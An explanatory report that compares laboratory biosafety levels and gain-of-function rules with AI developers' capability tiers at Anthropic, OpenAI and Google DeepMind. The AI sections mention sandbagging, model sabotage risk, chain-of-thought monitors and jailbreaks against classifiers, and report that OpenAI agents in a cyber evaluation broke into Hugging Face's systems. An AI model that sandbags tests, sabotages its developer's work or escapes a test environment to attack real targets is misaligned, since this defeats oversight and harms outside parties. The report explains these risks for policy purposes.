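BSL-3 is for agents that can cause serious or fatal disease when inhaled, such as the bacterium that causes tuberculosis. At this level, staff open infectious material only inside a cabinet. *Summary of Changes to the Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (2021), from the biosafety professionals' association ABSA International, also lists solid-front gowns, eye protection and, where needed, a second pair of gloves and a respirator. The building changes more than the clothing does, with entry through two self-closing doors in a row and ventilation that draws air inwards, as it did in the Apollo trailer.

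BSL-4 is for agents such as Ebola that often kill and usually have no vaccine or treatment. Staff either handle them in sealed cabinets with built-in gloves or wear full-body suits supplied with clean air. They shower before leaving. The laboratory is in a separate building or an isolated zone, with filtered exhaust air and decontaminated waste water.

### Risk groups

A risk group is a set of biological agents that pose a similar level of danger. The NIH sorts agents into four groups, based mainly on the disease they cause in healthy adults and whether doctors can prevent or treat it.

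| Risk group | Disease in healthy adults | Prevention or treatment | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| RG1 | None expected | Not needed | Harmless *E. coli* strains |
| RG2 | Rarely serious | Often available | Most coronaviruses |
| RG3 | Serious or lethal | May be available | The SARS and MERS viruses |
| RG4 | Likely to be serious or lethal | Not usually available | Ebola virus |

An RG3 agent does not always belong in a BSL-3 laboratory, even though the numbers match. The risk group describes the agent, and the biosafety level describes the conditions in which people work with it. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), which sets out a draft biosafety policy, calls the two scales "related but not equivalent".

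A risk assessment connects a pathogen's risk group to a biosafety level. Investigators first consider how severe the disease is, how it spreads, how small a dose can infect someone and whether treatments exist. They then consider the planned work. Needles, large volumes, infected animals and equipment that creates aerosols all raise the risk. Genetic modification can raise or lower it. For example, an RG3 virus too weakened to replicate might be safe at BSL-2. Work that sprays a milder respiratory virus into the air might need extra respiratory protection.

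Canada's influenza rules show how the level can change with the procedure. The Public Health Agency of Canada places seasonal strains in RG2 and lets laboratories handle them at containment level 2 (CL2), its counterpart to BSL-2. The agency treats a new strain as RG3 until it has assessed it, and laboratories normally handle such a strain at CL3. But many CL3 requirements are meant to stop airborne spread, so laboratories can sometimes do lower-risk work, such as certain diagnostic tests, at CL2 with extra precautions.

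Suppose a hospital takes a swab from a farm worker who may have caught a new bird flu. A technician may be able to test the swab to identify the virus at CL2, but growing the virus requires CL3, because culture produces far more of it than the swab contained and a spill would be much more dangerous. Once staff have completely inactivated the material, the agency no longer regulates work with it. US guidance for SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, similarly set BSL-2 for routine tests on swabs and BSL-3 for growing the virus.

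### Who decides

In the United States, the scientist leading a project makes the initial risk assessment and proposes the containment. An institutional biosafety committee then reviews the proposal, makes its own assessment and sets the level. The draft policy calls for the committee to have at least five members, including two who have no other connection to the institution and represent the surrounding community.

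NIH's current guidelines require a committee to get the agency's approval before lowering the containment for any project, according to a comparison NIH (2026) published alongside the draft. Under the draft, committees could lower containment themselves for RG2 agents, but NIH would still decide first-time requests for RG3 and RG4 agents. A single committee member could also approve some low-risk research.

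The draft covers more than the current guidelines, which apply only to research with recombinant or synthetic genetic material. It would add toxins, naturally occurring human pathogens, and prions, the misfolded proteins that cause some brain diseases. It would leave out genetically modified plants. NIH took comments until 19 October 2026, and the policy would take effect six months after NIH publishes a final version.

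This division of labour lets NIH focus on the most dangerous agents, but it depends on committees whose members mostly work for the institution that wants to do the research. The draft partly addresses this by requiring institutions to publish committee minutes and all incident reports on their websites. NIH's power also comes through its grants, so an institution with any NIH funding would have to apply the draft policy to all its covered research, while a company with none would not. Canada instead relies on legislation, which requires most laboratories that handle RG2 to RG4 human pathogens to have a licence.

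### New and modified agents

The NIH guidelines (2013) stated that unlisted agents do not automatically fall into RG1, the lowest-risk group, and that scientists should assess them by their known and potential properties and their relationship to listed agents. When MERS appeared, NIH announced in a Federal Register notice (2013) that it would place the new coronavirus in RG3 because of the severity of the illness. It had also placed the SARS coronavirus in RG3. NIH promised to reassess the MERS classification as it learned more about where the virus came from and how it spread.

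The draft American policy has a stricter default for emerging, novel or animal-borne agents. If the BMBL gives an agent neither a risk group nor a minimum level, the committee must ask NIH and may not approve the research until NIH authorises it. In Canada, a laboratory with a CL3 facility already knows where to handle a new influenza strain. This makes the Canadian default quicker in an outbreak, when scientists need to study a virus before officials have characterised it. The American default is safer for an agent that might need more than BSL-3, provided NIH answers quickly enough to avoid delaying laboratories.

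To assess a modified organism, reviewers start with its parent and then consider how the changes might affect the disease it causes, its spread or the hosts it can infect. This is harder when a designer combines sequences from several sources and no parent is obvious. Under the draft policy, reviewers should consider the highest risk group among the sources, what each sequence does and whether the combination could be more dangerous than its parts. They should initially assume that every sequence works as it did in its original host.

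Influenza has more specific rules because its genes sit on eight separate segments that different strains can exchange. Under the draft, a hybrid generally takes the containment level that matches the risk group of the virus that supplied most of its segments. A hybrid with six segments from an RG2 strain and two from an RG3 strain would go to BSL-2. But if those two came from the dangerous H5N1 bird flu lineage, a separate rule would require "BSL-3 enhanced" (BSL-3 with additional safeguards). The majority rule would be a poor guide there because a single segment might carry the trait that makes the virus dangerous.

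### The H5N1 dispute

H5N1 had killed many of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed between people. In late 2011, reports emerged that scientists had produced versions that spread efficiently, including through the air, between ferrets, which are a common stand-in for people in influenza research. Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States led the two experiments at the centre of the dispute. Both worked in laboratories with enhanced BSL-3 containment, and regulators had to decide whether that containment was enough for a virus that might now spread between people.

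The Public Health Agency of Canada acted quickly, placing efficiently transmissible H5N1 in Risk Group 4 (RG4) and requiring Containment Level 4 (CL4) for cultures and animal work in its *Biosafety Advisory* of 1 February 2012. The agency cited 574 confirmed human cases of natural H5N1 from 2003 to 2011, of which 337 (59%) were fatal. It added that the virus could kill people with no existing illness, that the engineered strains were not in circulation and that a release could be devastating.

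The evidence was weaker than the ruling suggests. The death rate came from confirmed cases of the natural virus, which probably left out many mild infections. Nobody knew whether the modified strains would be as lethal in people, or would spread among them as they had among ferrets. The agency relied heavily on news reports and outbreak bulletins for information about the experiments. Still, a strict temporary rule was reasonable for a virus that might start a pandemic, and the agency said it would review the classification as evidence came in.

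The United States already had special rules for H5N1. In 2009, NIH amended its guidelines to cover RG3 influenza viruses, including the 1918 pandemic strain. In its notice (Federal Register, 2009), NIH weighed the prospect of better vaccines and antiviral drugs against the risk of accidentally releasing a highly transmissible virus, and concluded that laboratories needed explicit, uniform containment rules.

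After the ferret experiments, NIH asked its Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee whether the October 2011 version of those rules was adequate for strains that spread between mammals through respiratory droplets. The committee met on 24 January 2013 with influenza experts and officials from health and agriculture agencies, and recommended extra safeguards, according to a Federal Register notice. NIH adopted additional containment measures that February, CDC reported, but the work stayed at enhanced BSL-3.

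Influenza researchers had voluntarily paused the experiments in January 2012. They ended the pause a year later, but only for countries that had decided what containment to require. Scientists working in the United States or with American funding had to wait for the US government to decide.

The two countries' definitions help explain why they disagreed. In Canada, RG4 means a high risk to both the individual and the community, and a deadly flu that spreads through the air fits that description well. In the American scheme, RG4 is for agents that cause diseases doctors usually cannot prevent or treat. Antiviral drugs and experimental vaccines existed for H5N1, so there was a case for RG3. BSL-4 laboratories were also scarce, and moving all the American work to them would have slowed it, or stopped it at some institutions, while Canada had little such work to disrupt.

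Canada had the better case if only the danger of an escape is considered. Drugs might save an infected technician, but they would not reliably stop the technician from infecting others before anyone noticed. However, the extra precautions in enhanced BSL-3 reduce the advantage of BSL-4. The remaining advantage depends on how often a leak would get past enhanced BSL-3 but not BSL-4, and neither government published a figure for that.

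The 2026 draft policy keeps enhanced BSL-3 for transmissible H5N1, along with the existing requirement for an occupational health plan. The Public Health Agency of Canada's current *Biosafety advisory* on ordinary H5N1 treats the virus as an RG3 agent, with requirements that depend on the sample and the activity.

The dispute also gave the funder a larger role. In February 2013 the US health department created a framework, described in *Department of Health and Human Services Framework on H5N1 DURC Research*, for deciding whether to fund proposals likely to produce transmissible H5N1. The funder now had a procedure for deciding whether an experiment was worth doing, whereas a biosafety committee could decide how carefully to do it.

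### SARS-related bat coronaviruses

Bats carry viruses related to the one that caused SARS, many of which have never been found in a person. Since most coronaviruses belong in RG2 and the SARS virus belongs in RG3, a scientist can make a case for putting these bat viruses in either group.

The question drew wide attention after the COVID-19 pandemic began in Wuhan. Shi Zhengli, who led research on bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, told *Science* in 2020 that her laboratory did its coronavirus work at BSL-2 or BSL-3. Ian Lipkin, an American virologist who had earlier argued that the pandemic virus was not engineered, later said that nobody should study bat viruses at BSL-2.

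BSL-2 is reasonable for bat coronavirus samples that nobody is trying to grow, because most of these viruses probably cannot infect people and BSL-3 would make large surveys much more expensive. The case for BSL-2 is weaker for live viruses that can enter human cells, because it does not routinely include the respiratory protection and airflow controls meant for airborne agents. NIH's advice to consider an unlisted agent's relatives also supports using BSL-3 for these live viruses. This reasoning does not depend on whether the COVID-19 pandemic started in a laboratory, which remains unresolved.

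### The WHO moves away from fixed levels

In December 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) published the fourth edition of its laboratory biosafety manual, which no longer organises precautions around four biosafety levels. All laboratories start with core requirements, such as good technique, training and safe waste disposal. If a risk assessment shows that these are not enough, they add "heightened control measures" chosen for the particular work. The few laboratories that handle the most dangerous agents need maximum containment.

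One reason for the change was that people confused risk groups with biosafety levels. They could then require an expensive laboratory for a safe procedure, or allow a risky procedure because the agent was in a low risk group. The WHO also considered human error and poor technique more common causes of laboratory infections than missing engineering controls. A complex ventilation system is of little use without reliable power and someone who can repair the system, so a poorer country might protect more people by spending the money on training and simple equipment.

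The main objection to a case-by-case system is that it needs people who can assess each case well. Small laboratories may lack them, and a manager under pressure can reach a convenient answer. Fixed levels also give inspectors and funders a checklist, and let scientists in different countries know roughly what "BSL-3" means. It is harder to compare two laboratories that each say they have adopted suitable heightened measures.

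The difference is smaller in practice than it sounds. The BMBL keeps its four levels but calls risk assessment its core principle, and the WHO's scheme still ranges from basic to maximum precautions. NIH has asked the public whether risk groups remain useful as a starting point, especially for genetically modified agents.

Both approaches lack data on how accidents happen. The NIH draft proposes a national centre to analyse incidents and near misses. Institutions could report near misses voluntarily and in confidence, and NIH would not use those reports for enforcement unless the incident had infected someone or released an agent into the environment.

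### US rules on dangerous gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger ability. Much of it is harmless, but experiments like those with H5N1 could make a pathogen more dangerous to people. In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and ordered a new policy. The United States Government (2026) issued that policy on 20 July, replacing one from 2024 that had replaced a series of rules dating back to 2012.

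The policy bars federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes, if it "could result in significant negative societal consequences". In plain words, the outcomes are:

1. making an agent more harmful, including by creating "mirror" organisms, whose molecules are mirror images of those in known life;
2. disrupting useful immunity or making a vaccine less effective;
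3. making the agent resist treatment or evade detection;
4. making it more stable, transmissible or easy to spread;
5. changing which hosts or tissues it can infect;
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
7. recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

The condition about serious consequences narrows this list the most. Changing the tissues a virus can infect is routine in some medical research, but most such changes could not start an epidemic or damage a country's agriculture. Engineering a bird flu to spread between mammals would produce the fourth and fifth outcomes and plausibly meet the condition too. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, reads the policy as prohibiting the kind of experiments that Fouchier and Kawaoka did.

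A higher biosafety level does not lift the ban. "Potential" dangerous research, which might produce one of these outcomes, can still be funded after an independent body reviews it. Applicants must show how they will modify the experiment so that it does not become dangerous research, and offering to do the same experiment at BSL-4 does not meet this requirement.

Scientists first decide whether their own proposal falls under the policy and attest to their answer in writing. If it might, they and a review group at their institution assess the risks and benefits. The national body then has about 90 days to make a recommendation, or 30 in an emergency or when national security requires it, and the funding agency decides. Scientists therefore have an incentive to deny a possible problem, because reporting one brings a long delay. To counter this, the national body may audit up to a quarter of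 the negative answers each year, and an institution can lose its federal life sciences funding for up to five years if an answer is false.

*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a summary from the health department's preparedness office (ASPR), describes the policy as "a single, clear standard". The policy is simpler than the rules it replaces, but applying it still takes judgement. Research has the "potential" for an outcome if experts would expect that outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood", and two careful experts could disagree about which likelihoods are non-trivial. Reviewers should also weigh the benefits of research on vaccines and treatments, but the policy doesn't explain how large a benefit would have to be.

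Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports that infectious disease and biosafety specialists are concerned the restrictions could leave the country less prepared for future outbreaks. The government replies that the policy does not prohibit developing essential medical products. This assurance protects vaccine projects more clearly than basic research into how a virus might adapt to people. Such research might help scientists recognise a dangerous strain, but it is also the research most likely to produce one.

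The ban covers only federal funding, so it does not stop a company from doing the same work with its own money. Institutions that receive federal life sciences funding must report any such research paid for from other sources. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* notes that earlier policies did not cover research without federal funding and that the executive order called for a strategy to govern it. The policy leaves that strategy to an interagency group and acknowledges that a complete ban would need legislation. The policy does not prohibit purely computational work, including the design of new biological agents, unless that work involves a country, institution or person on the government's list of concerns. It does apply once a project includes plans to make a dangerous design in the laboratory.

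One passage of the policy gives agencies 120 days, until 17 November 2026, to explain how they will apply it, and another gives them 180 days, until 16 January 2027. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) uses the shorter deadline, but NIH does not appear to have published its guidance by late November. Projects that NIH has identified as potentially dangerous gain-of-function research remain paused until the guidance is published and the national review body is in place.

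## AI safety levels: how a model is assigned to a tier

Some AI developers assign their models to tiers based on what the models could help people do, or could do on their own. The developer sets a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which its policy calls for stronger safeguards. It then tests each new model against the threshold. If the model has crossed it, or might have, the developer applies the safeguards for the higher tier. Anthropic published its first policy of this kind in September 2023 and loosely modelled its levels on the four biosafety levels.

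An AI developer usually writes the thresholds for each safety level, runs the tests, judges the results and chooses the safeguards, and it can change the thresholds later. A university laboratory has less discretion, since it cannot decide for itself which risk group Ebola belongs to.

### Testing for a dangerous ability

Developers cannot directly test whether a model would help a terrorist, so they rely on substitutes, such as exams on laboratory work, simulated computer break-ins, and trials that compare people who have the model with people who have only the internet. Scores depend on how hard the testers work to draw out the model's abilities, a process researchers call elicitation.

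Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a developer sets its threshold at solving 80% of a set of hacking tasks, and the model has a 55% chance of solving each task on the first attempt. If attempts are independent, its chance of solving a task at least once in three attempts is 1 − 0.45³, or about 91%, which is above the threshold. The 91% figure is more realistic for hacking, because a hacker can often tell whether an attack has worked. The 55% figure may be more realistic for someone seeking instructions for growing a pathogen, who might not know which of three answers was right.

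Anthropic (2026) admits in its policy's update log that some evaluations in the policy's first year left out basic techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts or letting the model reason step by step. It also finished one round of tests three days late. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk and lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six so that testers would not have to rush.

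Deployment safeguards limit what users can get from a model. In 2024 Anthropic planned four layers for its higher tier: checks on who gets access, classifiers that screen requests and answers in real time, later monitoring of conversations, and a rapid response to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's restrictions. Security safeguards keep people from stealing the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A thief could run the model without the deployment safeguards. Anthropic's security plans included requiring more than one person to approve access to the weights and planting fake weights as bait.

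### Anthropic's levels before 2026

The 2023 policy defined its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) by what a model could do.

| Level | Models it described in 2023 |
|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Systems with no meaningful catastrophic risk, such as a program that only plays chess |
| ASL-2 | Models with early signs of dangerous abilities, but little more useful to an attacker than a search engine |
| ASL-3 | Models that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that can act on their own to a limited extent |
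| ASL-4 and above | Not yet defined |

Version 2.0, in October 2024, redefined an ASL as a set of safeguards and introduced separate capability thresholds to determine which set a model needed. Version 2.1, in March 2025, added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. It also split the threshold for automated AI research in two. The lower one, AI R&D-4, covered models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, and the higher one covered models that could dramatically speed up progress.

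The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company deploy a model under ASL-2 if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. A model close to one therefore needed ASL-3 even if nobody had shown that it had crossed the threshold. Under the policy's pledge to pause, Anthropic had to find interim measures if it could not put ASL-3 in place. Failing that, it had to withdraw the model from use, or delete the weights if it could not secure them, and it was not to train a more capable model until its security met the required level.

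### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic first applied ASL-3 on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The relevant threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make and use CBRN weapons. In one trial, participants drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. According to the system card, the document Anthropic publishes on a new model's abilities and risks, participants who used Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as those who had only the internet.

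The result did not show that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, because a good written plan is much less than a working weapon. Anthropic said it had ruled out the risk for every earlier model but could not do so for Opus 4, so it applied ASL-3 as a precaution. It did rule out the need for ASL-4, and released the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 the same day under ASL-2.

Eight days before the release, version 2.2 of the policy narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. Until then, the standard had covered all insiders except highly sophisticated ones working for a state. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider a state had compromised. Anthropic calls the revision minor. The exclusion may have been realistic, because employees with legitimate access are very hard to guard against, but the company eased the standard just before it first had to comply.

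### Version 3 and the pledge to pause

Anthropic rewrote the policy in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The company had originally expected governments to recognise the risks as models improved and to work together on them. *Anthropic revises AI safety policy*, a news report, describes version 3.0 as a reassessment of that hope. Anthropic credited the old policy with speeding up its ASL-3 safeguards and prompting other developers to adopt similar frameworks. It also said it was still difficult to tell when a model had crossed a threshold.

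Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) moves the notes on ASLs to an appendix. It separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and relies on a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists safety goals, and on Risk Reports, which assess the danger from all the company's deployed models. Anthropic also dropped its promise to stop if its safeguards fell behind, and now commits to delay only while it has a significant lead over its competitors.

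Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, has criticised Anthropic for abandoning its unilateral commitments to slow or stop when it cannot give enough assurance about risk. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on the exchange, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered by listing choices that had required some sacrifice from the company, including its support for California's AI safety law, very aggressive filtering of biological requests, and a delay to one of its Mythos models.

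*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that pausing AI development is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. His argument has force, since a careful company that stops alone may only let a less careful one take the lead. But competition also tempts companies to release models before their safeguards are ready, so a pledge that lapses when competitors are close gives the least protection when that temptation is greatest.

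Anthropic has since amended the policy several times. In April, version 3.1 clarified that the company could still pause whenever it chose. Version 3.2 allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. Version 3.3, in May, changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July.

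### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023, with four levels of risk. In April 2025 it cut them to two, High and Critical. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines High capability as one that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical capability as one that could introduce "unprecedented new pathways" to such harm. The updated framework applies both levels to three areas.

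| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process of making one without people |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks, for example by automating them against reasonably well-defended targets | Finds unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and writes working attacks on them without people, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a broad goal |
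| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to have "sufficiently minimized" the risks of a High model before deploying it. A Critical model also requires safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. A model that can break into well-defended systems could do damage from inside the company's own network before it is released.

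An internal Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards. The company's management makes the final decision, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

The 2025 critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the framework is a weak commitment because it states no level of assurance. The objection is persuasive, since two executives could read "sufficiently minimized" very differently and both claim to have followed the rule. The critique also points out that OpenAI had not yet worked out how it would respond to a Critical model.

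The 2025 revision listed several abilities that OpenAI wanted to understand better before setting firm levels for them. One was sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. A model that did this undetected could be assigned to a lower tier than its abilities warranted.

### Google DeepMind's critical capability levels

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024, uses critical capability levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without mitigations. The September 2025 version covers CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people's beliefs and the automation of AI research, and it explores how to handle models that might undermine human control. The company sets alert thresholds below the critical levels to give warning before a model reaches them. In August 2025 its Gemini 2.5 Deep Think model reached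 the alert threshold for CBRN weapons, and the company added safeguards as a precaution while it continued its assessment. The framework recommends a level of security for each critical level and calls for a written safety case before a wide release.

### From ChatGPT agent to GPT-6 Astra

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can operate a computer and carry out long tasks, and treated it as High in biology. The company had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but applied the safeguards anyway, much as Anthropic had done two months earlier. In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as High in cybersecurity on the same precautionary basis.

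The choice of area affects which safeguards apply. High ratings in biology and cybersecurity both call for protection against malicious users, but according to the 2025 critique, cybersecurity is the only area of the framework that also triggers safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

Astra was the first OpenAI model that might have reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, reports that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. It had assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. OpenAI put Astra in isolated testing environments, restricted its access to networks and tools, and set up monitors that read its chain of thought, the working it writes out before it answers. If a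 monitor flags a high-risk action, security staff can interrupt the model.

OpenAI also paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the stricter controls, so some of that work must have been going on without them. The framework requires the developer to protect a Critical model during development, which is difficult to do on time because the developer learns what the model can do only after training much of it. To do this on time, OpenAI would have had to apply the controls to every large training run from the start, before it had any test results.

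An accident had already shown that the tests could be dangerous. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI says Astra was not involved. To find out whether a model can attack well-defended targets, testers have to let it try, and if the test environment fails to contain it, the model may attack a real company. OpenAI responded in part by recommending security controls to the outside organisations that run its riskier tests.

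By 18 August OpenAI was citing preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the Critical threshold. The company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes work to strengthen monitoring and containment at every stage of training. On 1 September OpenAI classified the model as Critical, and two days later it began to release it as GPT-6 Astra. Ordinary customers could use the model for programming, but only a small group of testers got its full cyber abilities.

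The release complied with the framework, which allows a developer to deploy a Critical model if the safeguards are good enough. But it makes the tier depend on the restrictions. A reliable jailbreak would give ordinary users access to abilities that OpenAI had judged too dangerous for them.

### Mythos 5 and the line between CB-1 and CB-2

Version 3 of Anthropic's policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for help with known weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced actors seeking such weapons, but judged that the model had not crossed CB-2.

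The two findings are compatible. A well-funded group might save months by using the model to plan experiments, find suppliers and solve laboratory problems for a known agent, and still be unable to design a new one. But the distinction is difficult to test, because a team that is good at working with known pathogens already has most of the skills it would need for a new one. The developer has to estimate how much of the missing skill the model can supply.

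The timing was also a reason for doubt, because Anthropic had revised the CB-2 threshold on 26 May, about two weeks before it published its finding on Mythos 5. Anthropic said the new wording would better match the threat it was concerned about. This may well be true, since a developer learns more about a threat as models get closer to it. Anthropic also published a marked-up copy so readers could compare the two texts. Still, the result would be easier to trust if the company had fixed the threshold before it knew what its next model could do.

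By August, Anthropic was acting as though its models had crossed the threshold for significantly helping people to make or use chemical and biological weapons, according to the investment platform Webull. Once a company assumes this, public safety depends on its safeguards. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is about the company's 186-page document, points out an eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers that the company had not noticed earlier. When Anthropic disclosed the gap, it revised its rating for non-novel weapons, which had been based on more protection than was in place during those months.

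Anthropic has since improved its search for such weaknesses. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes an automated system that looks for jailbreaks in the classifiers for chemical and biological weapons. The aim was to match everything that hundreds of outsiders could find through the company's bug bounty, which pays people to report flaws. Anthropic compared the system with the bounties it ran between April and September 2026 and declared the goal complete on 6 October, almost three months early.

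Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) describes them as variants of the same model. Only organisations that Anthropic has vetted for cybersecurity or biomedical research can use Mythos. A vaccine laboratory may need answers that Anthropic would refuse to give a stranger, so vetting partly replaces the filters that apply to everyone else.

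### A threshold that Anthropic expects to meet

The dispute with the most evidence concerns automated AI research. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, but conceded that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it liked. Anthropic had treated Opus 4 as having crossed the weapons threshold, but for Opus 4.6 it instead wrote a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work. This was close to what the policy would have required above the threshold.

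Version 3 replaced that threshold with one that can be met in two ways, which Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. A single model could be good enough to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Alternatively, AI could help double the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much improvement as two years would at the baseline rate. This second route also requires that automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling and that further acceleration seems likely.

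Anthropic's August Risk Report put the acceleration below the threshold, a factor of 2. METR, a California non-profit that evaluates AI models, checked the section with access to an unredacted copy and calculated from Anthropic's own figures that the factor was 1.97, or about 11 days less progress per year than the threshold requires. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, although most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

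No measure of AI progress is accurate enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR's broader assessment, which ran into October, estimated that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who concluded from the assessment and the policy that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already.

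Anthropic changed its position within days. On 9 November it stated in the system card for Mythos 5.2 that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". On 10 November, in a filing for its stock market listing, the company disclosed that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's policy page or in its newsroom. The policy reasonably allows a finding based on expectation. Benchmark scores show how fast research was going when the developer built the tested models, so a company that waited for them would always act late.

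Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. The policy describes plans to record all critical AI development inside the company and to use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by insiders, including AI systems. Anthropic also makes stronger recommendations for the industry, but says it cannot commit to following them on its own.

Anthropic has slowed down somewhat anyway. On 30 November its chief executive, Amodei, announced in an essay that the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. He also said that Anthropic had delayed initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in the meantime. No safety incident had prompted the delay. However, he recommended in the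 same essay a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which is more than four times as long as the one Anthropic adopted.

### Can outsiders check the result?

METR had already found, in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, that the first Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion that the danger of Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. This finding does not mean that the risk was high.

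The reviewers got better access in the autumn, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts that this made METR's work harder to check. He says the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would make the risks worse. His reason is plausible, but the redactions leave the public relying on a reviewer whose evidence the company controls. Anthropic has also begun to work with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's.

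Another weakness is that developers choose which dangers to assess. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz finds it odd that Anthropic leaves cyberattacks out of its core threat models, though he understands the argument that they are not catastrophic enough on their own. OpenAI gave its first Critical rating to a model for its cybersecurity abilities. A model with the same abilities would not cross any comparable threshold at Anthropic, however carefully the company tested it.

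Companies also have a commercial interest in which tier a model is assigned to. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at a valuation of about $1 trillion when it made its finding on AI research. The listing may have encouraged candour, because misleading investors about a known risk can bring legal penalties, whereas the company writes its own safety policy.

### When a published framework becomes law

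California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, turns some of these promises into legal duties. It applies most strictly to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. If they change it materially, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027.

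The European Union's AI Act goes further in one respect, because it requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks whatever their own policies say. Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed. Under the code, developers define tiers of risk by what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. The duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The accord that American developers signed at the White House in September 2026 is voluntary.

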